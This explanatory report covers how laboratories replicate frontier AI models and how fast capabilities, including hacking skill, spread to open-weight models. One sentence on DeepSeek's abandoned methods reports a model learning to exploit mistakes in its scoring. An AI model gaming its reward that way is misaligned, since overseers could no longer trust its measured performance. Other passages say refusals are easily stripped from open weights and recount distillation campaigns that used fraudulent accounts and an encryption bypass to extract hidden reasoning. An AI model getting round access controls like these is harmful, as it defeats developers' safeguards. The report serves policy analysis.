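The cuts did little to limit what was freely available, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. They also didn't stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from matching Mythos 5 on AISI's networks. They may have made more difference to exploit development, which AISI did not test in December.

Leaving material out of training could still be a more durable safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. People who have the weights can often remove refusals easily, but they would need suitable training data and enough computing power to train a very large model to restore missing skills. Judging by Moonshot's figures, a developer would have to leave out much more material to keep a strong programming model from being good at hacking, and other developers of open models would have to do the same.

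### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing gave some defenders access to Mythos Preview from April, and reports of newly found software flaws rose sharply. According to jc-aiwiki, Epoch could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model, because spending on finding flaws had also surged. Governments moved more slowly. On 22 June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would greatly worsen cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) blamed infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk for slowing preparations.

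For a while, the spread to open weights seemed to do little harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in the early autumn that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold more than a month earlier with little visible effect. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He made this argument before what people called Black October, a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Afterward, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

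His first argument was weaker than it looked, because GLM-5.3 scored five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index and had been available for only a few weeks. The Black October disclosures are ambiguous too, because they show that people found and reported flaws, but not how many attackers were using open models. Lambert took the strain on emergency response teams as a sign that the system was working.

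After defenders find a flaw, they also have to get the fix to users. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed in a controlled test that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws in six releases of Firefox after the fixes were public but before users received them. Each exploit cost about $1,000. Using a head start to find flaws therefore helps defenders less if updates go out slowly.

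Open models help defenders as well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that such systems could fend off millions of attacks. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI thought this was overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as ransomware gangs can.

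Defenders now face the same problem with more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed AISI's hardest network in every run they finished. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

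## Case studies of AI models rebuilt by other laboratories

A benchmark curve shows when a laboratory caught up with the leader, but not what the laboratory was doing before then. The laboratory may have been training a model the whole time, waiting for chips, or working on something else because it doubted that the leader's result mattered. The history of a single model sometimes shows which of these happened. The best-studied case is GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020 and offered only through its own service.

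### GPT-3, Gopher and OPT-175B

In 2022 Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities studied GPT-3 and eight other language models in detail and consulted about 30 experts. He found that DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had trained a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. But nobody published a successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

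The seven-month figure makes imitation look faster than it was, because DeepMind had begun work on larger language models before GPT-3 was published. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that this work began soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". DeepMind also did not disclose Gopher until a year after training it, so an outsider comparing the two papers' dates would have put the lag at 19 months.

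The 23 months, on the other hand, were mostly not spent building anything. By Cottier's estimates, Meta needed 78 days to get from the start of the project to a trained model, and then took about four months to publish. Meta must therefore have started roughly 16 months after the GPT-3 paper. Waiting made the job much cheaper, as his estimates show (90% confidence intervals in brackets):

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
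|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final training run. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which is up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. By then, Meta could also draw on more published advice about training large models, and on free software for doing it.

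It is doubtful that OPT-175B equalled GPT-3. Cottier accepted a model as equal if its benchmark scores were within 2%, and OPT-175B only just qualified, averaging about 2% lower on 14 tests. Readers objected that people who had used both models found OPT-175B much worse. Cottier replied that he probably wouldn't count it as a successful replication if he were starting again. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately.

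### What held GPT-3's followers up

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise in machine learning and engineering as the second. For an average project of this kind, he estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as assembling the raw text. The first ratio understates the importance of expertise because it includes engineers' salaries but not the difficulty of finding anyone who had trained such a large model.

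A larger budget could partly make up for less skill. Cottier estimates that a developer with about $2 million for compute in 2022 would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team could have afforded failed runs and less efficient training, so four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

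EleutherAI, an independent research collective, made the only other explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3 that Cottier knew of. CoreWeave, a cloud company, gave it free computing time, but not enough for a full-size model. In February 2022, EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and performs worse. The model's main contributor estimated a 40–50% chance that the team had the necessary skill and lacked only compute.

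Most developers who followed GPT-3 did not try to copy it exactly. Cottier counts nine similar models that preceded OPT-175B, but their developers had changed something, such as the size, the training method or the main language, and none made the weights widely available. He is 85% confident that every publicly known model came from a company that had more than $10 million and specialized partly in machine learning, or from a partnership that included one. No university or government laboratory had built one alone. The 23-month lag therefore partly reflects how few developers wanted an exact copy, and is weak evidence of how long a determined, well-funded imitator would have needed.

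### What helped them

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped followers up, donated or subsidized compute second, and free training software third. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about seven weeks after OpenAI quietly published its paper, then jumped when early users began posting examples of the model writing working code. Cottier could not establish whether the excitement changed any particular laboratory's plans, so ranking publicity first is partly a judgement.

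Technical details saved other laboratories only modest amounts of compute and time. OpenAI had published GPT-3's training settings, and Cottier estimates that such a disclosure saves a follower about 8% of the compute. EleutherAI saved about a month by adopting the settings instead of searching for its own. The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more engineers to write it. Such details help weaker laboratories most, but those laboratories are also the least likely to have enough compute to use them.

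Cottier concludes that the strongest followers, Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. They had not realized how useful such models would be, or how predictably they would improve with size. A former Google engineer told him that the company clearly had the resources before OpenAI did but might not have made such a model a priority. Google took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with its PaLM model, more than twice as long as DeepMind, which had been paying closer attention to the subject.

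Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published its results, another developer would have taken about six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. The estimate rests on trends in training compute and a few people's recollections. It is also hard to tell whether other developers lacked the insight or lacked permission to act on it. Irving's account suggests that some researchers at DeepMind already believed in larger models, and that GPT-3 helped them win the organization's support. In either case, the demonstration removed the obstacle, and keeping the method secret would have done little to prevent that.

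### AlphaFold: a method known only in outline

Compute was a much smaller obstacle for AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind demonstrated it in late 2020 at CASP14, a competition for such systems, but didn't publish the full method until July 2021. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), outsiders knew in the meantime that AlphaFold 2 went straight from a set of related protein sequences to a structure, and that its last stage handled a shape consistently however it was rotated. They also knew that it used attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input bear on each other. They didn't know the exact architecture, the measure of error DeepMind trained it to reduce, or the other innovations in its training.

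A team at the University of Washington worked out the rest by experiment. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, Baek (2021) and her colleagues write that "in the absence of a published method" they tried many ways of passing information between parts of a network. They first got good results with two parallel tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids, and this version did considerably better than the runner-up at CASP14. They then added a third track for the positions of atoms in space and let information flow back and forth among all three. The resulting network did the same job as AlphaFold 2 in a partly different way, since AlphaFold 2 had only two tracks and worked on atom positions at a later stage.

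The team's system, RoseTTAFold, appeared in the journal *Science* on 15 July 2021, seven months after the demonstration and the same day DeepMind published its paper. UW Medicine's announcement, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, said the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Biologists could already use RoseTTAFold for free, and many did, so it was an adequate substitute for them.

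These academics were probably better prepared than anyone else in the world to follow DeepMind, because their laboratory had produced the runner-up at CASP14. They also needed little enough compute for a university to supply. They trained RoseTTAFold on 64 chips for four weeks, using about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 had taken, according to Epoch AI's estimates. GPT-3 had taken roughly 200 times as much as RoseTTAFold. The remaining obstacle was that the team knew DeepMind's method only in outline, and they took seven months to overcome most of it.

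DeepMind's next version provides a rough comparison. In May 2024 the company published a detailed description of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but withheld the code until November. In September, four months after the paper, a start-up called Chai Discovery released Chai-1, a model of similar design with similar reported accuracy. The fuller description probably helped Chai Discovery come closer to DeepMind's accuracy, and in less time, than the RoseTTAFold team had. But Chai Discovery could also build on three years of public work since AlphaFold 2, so the description alone can't explain the difference between seven months and four.

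### How long DeepSeek took to match o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of what are now called reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. It didn't publish the details of its method. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025.

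*How far behind are open models* puts this lag at 4.3 months because R1 beat some of o1-preview's individual benchmark scores as soon as it was released. Cloutier and colleagues put it at 8.5 months because they average several benchmarks. On that average, which is scaled so that the best model of the period scores 100, the first R1 was still 12.1 points short, and only the updated R1 of May 2025 closed the gap.

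DeepSeek's own comparison would support an even shorter lag. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set the model beside a stronger version of o1 dated 17 December 2024, only five weeks before R1's release. These are some of the results:

| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
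| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek's R1 was level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and close behind in programming contests, both areas where a computer can easily check answers during training. It was further behind o1 at editing code and recalling facts. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

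The lag is much longer on WeirdML, a harder test that asks models to solve 19 unfamiliar machine-learning problems by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that no open-weight model had caught up with o1 on it after 11 months, even though the updated R1 and several other Chinese models had appeared by then. The lag behind o1 thus ranged from five weeks to more than 11 months, depending on the test and the version of each model. Four months is a fair estimate of how long another developer took to reproduce the central advance, a model that gets much better at checkable problems by reasoning at length, but it is too short for matching o1 as a whole.

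### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published far more about its method than OpenAI had. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked each one by comparing the result with the known solution or running the code against tests. The training method then compared each answer with the others in its group:

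A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Each right answer then gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for laying answers out correctly, which this example ignores.) The training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. Because the group supplies its own standard of comparison, DeepSeek didn't need to train a second large model to estimate how good an answer should be, as the usual method requires.

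DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, without any human-written solutions to imitate. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then turned it into R1 by adding several stages of training that used readable examples of reasoning, about 800,000 selected answers, and rewards for being helpful and harmless.

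According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero and R1 from the base model took 147,000 hours of chip time, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for about two-thirds of the total. The figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the training of the base model, and a lab repeating the work would need a strong base model too. DeepSeek had first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on the AIME mathematics exam. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much total training compute as o1, though its number for o1 is a guess.

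The paper also describes two approaches that DeepSeek gave up. One rewarded individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or tell whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring. The other searched through possible continuations of an answer, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had searched through moves in Go, but there were too many continuations to search well. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible without showing which of these approaches to avoid. DeepSeek gave later developers that information, along with downloadable weights. People also distilled smaller reasoning models from R1.

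R1 was only partly a response to o1. DeepSeek researchers had proposed the training method in a paper in early 2024, months before o1-preview appeared, and the company built its base model for general use. The four months therefore show how fast a developer could move when it already had most of what it needed. If allegations that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models are true, R1 was also less of an independent achievement.

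Anthropic, a well-resourced American rival, may have moved even faster, rebuilding the basic technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Epoch AI's writer had heard this by word of mouth and found it plausible, but a single second-hand report can't establish it. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the report is true, Anthropic spent most of that time turning a working technique into a product. Two weeks would also fit Cottier's finding that leading laboratories mainly need to learn what is worth doing.

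### Slow matches and recent ones

GPT-4 took much longer to match than o1. OpenAI released it in March 2023 without disclosing its size or training method. The first open-weight model to equal it on WeirdML was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released 16 months later in July 2024. Llama 3.1 405B was also the first open-weight model to match the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on the average that Cloutier and colleagues use for the period. Llama 2, Meta's best model a year earlier, had scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

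Cottier's study separates the obstacles to replicating GPT-3, but no study does the same for GPT-4. The two most likely obstacles are OpenAI's secrecy about its methods and the cost of training such a large model from scratch. R1's developers could add a comparatively cheap stage of training to a base model they already had, while anyone who wanted to match GPT-4 in 2023 had to build the base model first. That difference would explain why the reasoning advance spread faster than GPT-4 had, even though OpenAI kept both methods secret.

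Other laboratories also narrowed OpenAI's lead in this period because OpenAI was concentrating on cheaper and faster versions of GPT-4. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored within 1.4 points of GPT-4o, then seven months old, on the same average. But OpenAI had opened a new gap three months earlier with o1-preview.

Even a laboratory that knew exactly how to rebuild a leading model would need time to train it. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustration, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Epoch AI also finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. They would need far fewer experiments if they could copy what the leaders had learned.

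Outsiders know less about how followers closed the more recent gaps. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro much as DeepSeek built R1, by further training a model it already had, but Moonshot has not given a comparable account of what went wrong.

The table measures time from public demonstrations. The entries for GPT-4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are less certain than the others because nobody has published a close study of either.

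| Case | Lag | Follower | Main obstacle | Main aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → Gopher | 7 months to a trained model, 19 to publication | DeepMind, a leading laboratory | Doubt about the value of larger models | GPT-3's results |
| GPT-3 → OPT-175B | 23 months, with equality disputed | Meta, which shared the weights with researchers | Compute, then expertise | Cheaper computation, published settings and free software |
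| GPT-3 → GPT-NeoX-20B | Never matched | EleutherAI, an independent collective | Compute, and possibly expertise | Donated compute |
| AlphaFold 2 → RoseTTAFold | 7 months to a somewhat weaker system | Academics who had been runners-up | Unpublished method | Their own expertise and an outline of the design |
| AlphaFold 3 → Chai-1 | 4 months | A start-up | Withheld code and weights | A detailed paper and earlier public work |
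| GPT-4 → Llama 3.1 405B | 16 months | Meta, with open weights | Probably compute and an undisclosed method | Unclear |
| o1-preview → R1 | 4.3 months on some tests, 8.5 on an average of several | DeepSeek, with open weights | Finding a training method that worked | A strong base model and problems with checkable answers |
| Claude Mythos Preview → Kimi K3.1 Pro (hacking) | 6.5 months | Moonshot, a Chinese developer | Unclear | A strong base model and more post-training |

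## Tests of how far information alone carries an imitator

The laboratories that followed GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1 differed in money, skill and information, so their histories can't isolate the effect of information. A few studies come closer because they limited what imitators could know or compared imitators who knew different amounts.

### A bomb design from public sources

In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to test whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a credible weapon from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The name came from the worry about which country would get the bomb next.

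David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, the supervisors dealt with them only in writing so that they could not learn from a facial expression that they were on the right track.

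The managers had planned for one year, but the team took almost three and used about three person-years of work. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, later told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The team chose a harder design than necessary, partly because the problem appealed to them, so a government in a hurry might have needed less time. Two reviewers pointed out that a real country might prefer quick results.

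The verdict was an expert judgement of a paper design, since nobody built the device. The rules also let the team assume that their imaginary country had the laboratories, factories and nuclear material it needed. The report estimated that the plant for making the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. (The Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained an American design, still took years to build such plants.)

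Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have designed the bomb, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known, and they had two decades of newer publications to read.

### Lasers that nobody could build from the papers

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half that pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill reached seven British laboratories that had built or were building one by the summer of 1971.

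Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser also failed.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always contained enough to prove the achievement but never enough for others to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. More open articles would have removed that part of the obstacle.

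The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly by hand and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the group that got stuck could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours.

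Collins acknowledged that he had picked a favourable case, a device so new that nobody had learned its tricks as a student. He also didn't claim that written instructions could never be enough. One American laboratory was working from an unusually full article, with scale drawings and part numbers, but it had first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a much longer delay, in which scientists elsewhere needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. He attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge.

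The Livermore and laser results are compatible because the imitators had different tasks. Dobson and Selden only had to produce a convincing design, while the laser builders had to make a working machine and got stuck during construction, a stage the Livermore rules assumed could be completed. The bomb designers could also check much of their work by calculation, which the laser's developers could not do. One developer told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. The Livermore team reached a similar limit with thermonuclear weapons, where they saw no way to produce a credible design without a test explosion. Information seems to help imitators most when they can use established theory to find mistakes before building anything.

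AI development shares features with both cases. A computer carries out a training program's instructions exactly, so a complete copy can be run without special skill. But theory does not reliably predict which training recipe will work, so developers mostly find out by trying, which is expensive for a large model.

### What a model's answers carry

Distillation can pass on a skill that nobody has described in writing. The s1 experiment by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, shows the steps at their simplest:

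1. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science.
2. They had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer to each.
3. They dropped badly formatted examples and most questions that smaller models could already solve, then chose 1,000 covering 50 subjects.
4. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to predict Gemini's text piece by piece. Each adjustment made the piece that Gemini had actually written next a little more likely.
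5. They tested the result on questions that were not in the training set.

The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 8 correct answers to 15 (50%). It reached 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" to its reasoning to keep it from finishing too early. OpenAI's o1-preview, then about four months old, had scored 44.6%.

Nearly half of Gemini's 1,000 solutions were wrong, so the student model probably learned a way of working more than a set of answers. The choice of examples also mattered, since 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results and using all 59,000 gave little improvement. The success did not extend to GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where the s1 model scored 59.6% and o1-preview scored 73.3%.

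DeepSeek did the same thing on a larger scale, training Qwen models of several sizes on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
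| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME but only about a seventh lower on the easier MATH problems. Its 28.9% on AIME was still slightly better than the 26.7% that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model some 20 times its size, scored before the s1 team trained it. The 7B result is striking because DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had not meaningfully improved the AIME performance of an earlier model of that size. The comparison is loose because the two models had different starting points, but it suggests that a small model can be taught a method it could not have discovered through reinforcement learning.

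Two years earlier, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) had reported much less impressive results from open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. People hired to compare answers thought the imitations were strong, but the imitations did no better on standard benchmarks than the models they had started from. They had picked up ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, but those trained on a broad range of its answers scored no higher than the original models on a test of factual questions, and sometimes lower.

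The difference probably comes from what the students copied. An answer about one historical event doesn't contain the facts needed for a question about another, whereas a page of mathematical reasoning shows a method that works on other problems. The later students were also stronger to begin with, and neither s1 nor the R1 distillations separate the two explanations. Facts have remained a weak point. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

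Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of distilling Claude, but Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone is enough to produce broad reasoning ability. A model usually also needs its own reinforcement learning, and the follower has to build the environments for that training.

### Hints of different detail

Researchers can vary information much more precisely when the imitator is an AI agent, because they can restart it from the same point with different instructions. Zhao, Magka and colleagues did this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under three minutes by May 2025. Some of their methods work on far larger models, and Moonshot used one to train Kimi K2.

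For each of 19 steps between one record and the next, the agent received the older program and tried to match the newer one. It got no hint, or one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the code change), a description in ordinary prose, and a short imitation of a research paper. The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record).

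If the record fell from 200 seconds to 180 and the agent reached 190, it scored 50%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, recovered 40–43% with pseudocode but only 16–26% with the prose description and 12–25% with the imitation paper, depending on how it searched for solutions. Its best result with all three hints was 46%. The hint closest to working code helped most, and the kind of account a laboratory might publish helped much less.

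DeepSeek's R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and broke the program. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether o3-mini could build on its own work when given every hint. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human record instead of its own work. Errors that hardly matter in one replication can therefore ruin a series of them, and a frontier model depends on a long series of improvements.

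These were models from early 2025, and agents soon did better at the same contest. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a system that used OpenAI's o3 to beat the best time as of August 2025. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system cut the time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, becoming the third AI system to contribute a record. These agents found improvements that nobody had shown them, though Aster's was a 1.6% gain from tidying up the program's memory use and avoiding repeated calculations. Neither result shows how well newer agents would do on the original 19 steps.

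### Whether AI agents now supply the know-how

A laser builder in 1971 had to visit someone who had already built a laser. An AI agent might replace part of that visit, because it has absorbed a lot of other people's code and can make and correct mistakes quickly. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent designed around Collins's later classification of what scientists leave out of their papers. The agent examined code from related work to find details that authors assume their readers know. It ran its own program repeatedly to gain something like practical experience, and it searched many similar projects for practices common in the field.

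On 40 recent papers, the agent's programs performed within 10% of the originals on average, compared with 35% for the best existing tool. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, so the difference came from how the agents worked. Removing the trial runs widened the gap the most, to about 50%. Removing the habits of the field widened it to 37–39% in the two areas tested, and removing the detailed comparison with related code widened it to 22–25%.

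Anyone who can run the program and see what goes wrong may thus be able to recover much of what looks like tacit knowledge in computing. But Li and colleagues count as tacit knowledge only what a paper omits and their fullest set of resources can recover, so they could not have found any that is unrecoverable. The papers also concerned fairly small systems, such as product recommenders, for which a trial run costs little.

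Skill at replication can be trained. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents papers with one results figure blacked out and an hour on part of one chip to reproduce the figure. They trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model, to plan the work and direct GPT-5.5, which wrote the code. On papers from fields outside Faraday's training, an AI judge scored it 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone and 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8. Faraday's advantage was in scientific judgement, such as shrinking an experiment without changing what it tested. Human experts also preferred Faraday when they compared runs in which the judge had favoured it.

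*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results. It tested whether four agents could reproduce the central results of 100 papers from a leading AI conference, and grouped the papers by what the original researchers had released.

| Released with the paper | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
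| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data but no code | Write the code, train the model, then test it | 15% |

The agent succeeds less often when it receives less information, although papers released without code may also be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Human researchers can do much better given time. Salunkhe and colleagues cite Edward Raff, who reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code.

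Lack of compute rarely explains the failures. Failed attempts used 29% of their compute allowance on average, and the most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any of it against the paper's figures. Better agents may well avoid this lapse in working practice. At the middle level in the table, the best agent already reached at least a partial result on about 70% of papers, compared with 27% for the weakest. The test left out the strongest closed models, so it probably understates what agents could do by September 2026.

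AI agents therefore shorten some of the work of replication, mainly where a trial takes little compute and its result is easy to check. None of these experiments covers replicating a frontier model, where one trial can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Followers without access to the best closed models can still use agents that run on open-weight models. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes three such models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, doing research on the NanoGPT speedrun for days at a time. The models devised small side experiments before committing to a training run, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so about six times as often with one set of supporting software as with another.

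Leading laboratories also use agents, and can run more copies of better ones. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that the resulting boost to the leaders' research was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. Agents could therefore help followers copy past advances faster and still leave them as far behind as before, or further.

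## Investigations of distillation, theft and the movement of staff

Laboratory experiments show that a model can learn to reason by training on another model's outputs, but they do not show how much companies have gained this way. American companies and agencies have published a good deal of evidence that Chinese developers collected such outputs on a large scale. They have published less evidence about which models were trained on those outputs, and very little about how much time this saved.

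### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts.

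Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched metadata from other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans. Evidence of this kind could establish who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records.

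Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax. Within 24 hours, MiniMax had switched nearly half its requests to the new model. A follower that reacts this fast can start collecting data almost as soon as a leader releases a model, though it still has to filter the data and train on it.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic said the activity ran from 22 April to 5 June, which works out at an average of about 640,000 exchanges a day. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, puts the total for all four companies at 44.8 million exchanges or more. SCSP cautions that these are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody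 has independently verified the counts.

On 30 September, OpenAI made a narrower accusation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract its models' reasoning, which is normally hidden from users. The activity began in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but published no evidence for this and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

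| Accuser | Accused | Reported scale | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, marking of answers, politically safe replies |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agent tasks, programming, computer vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Programming by agents, use of tools |
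| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Agent tasks, software engineering, long tasks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users at the two-day peak | Hidden reasoning |

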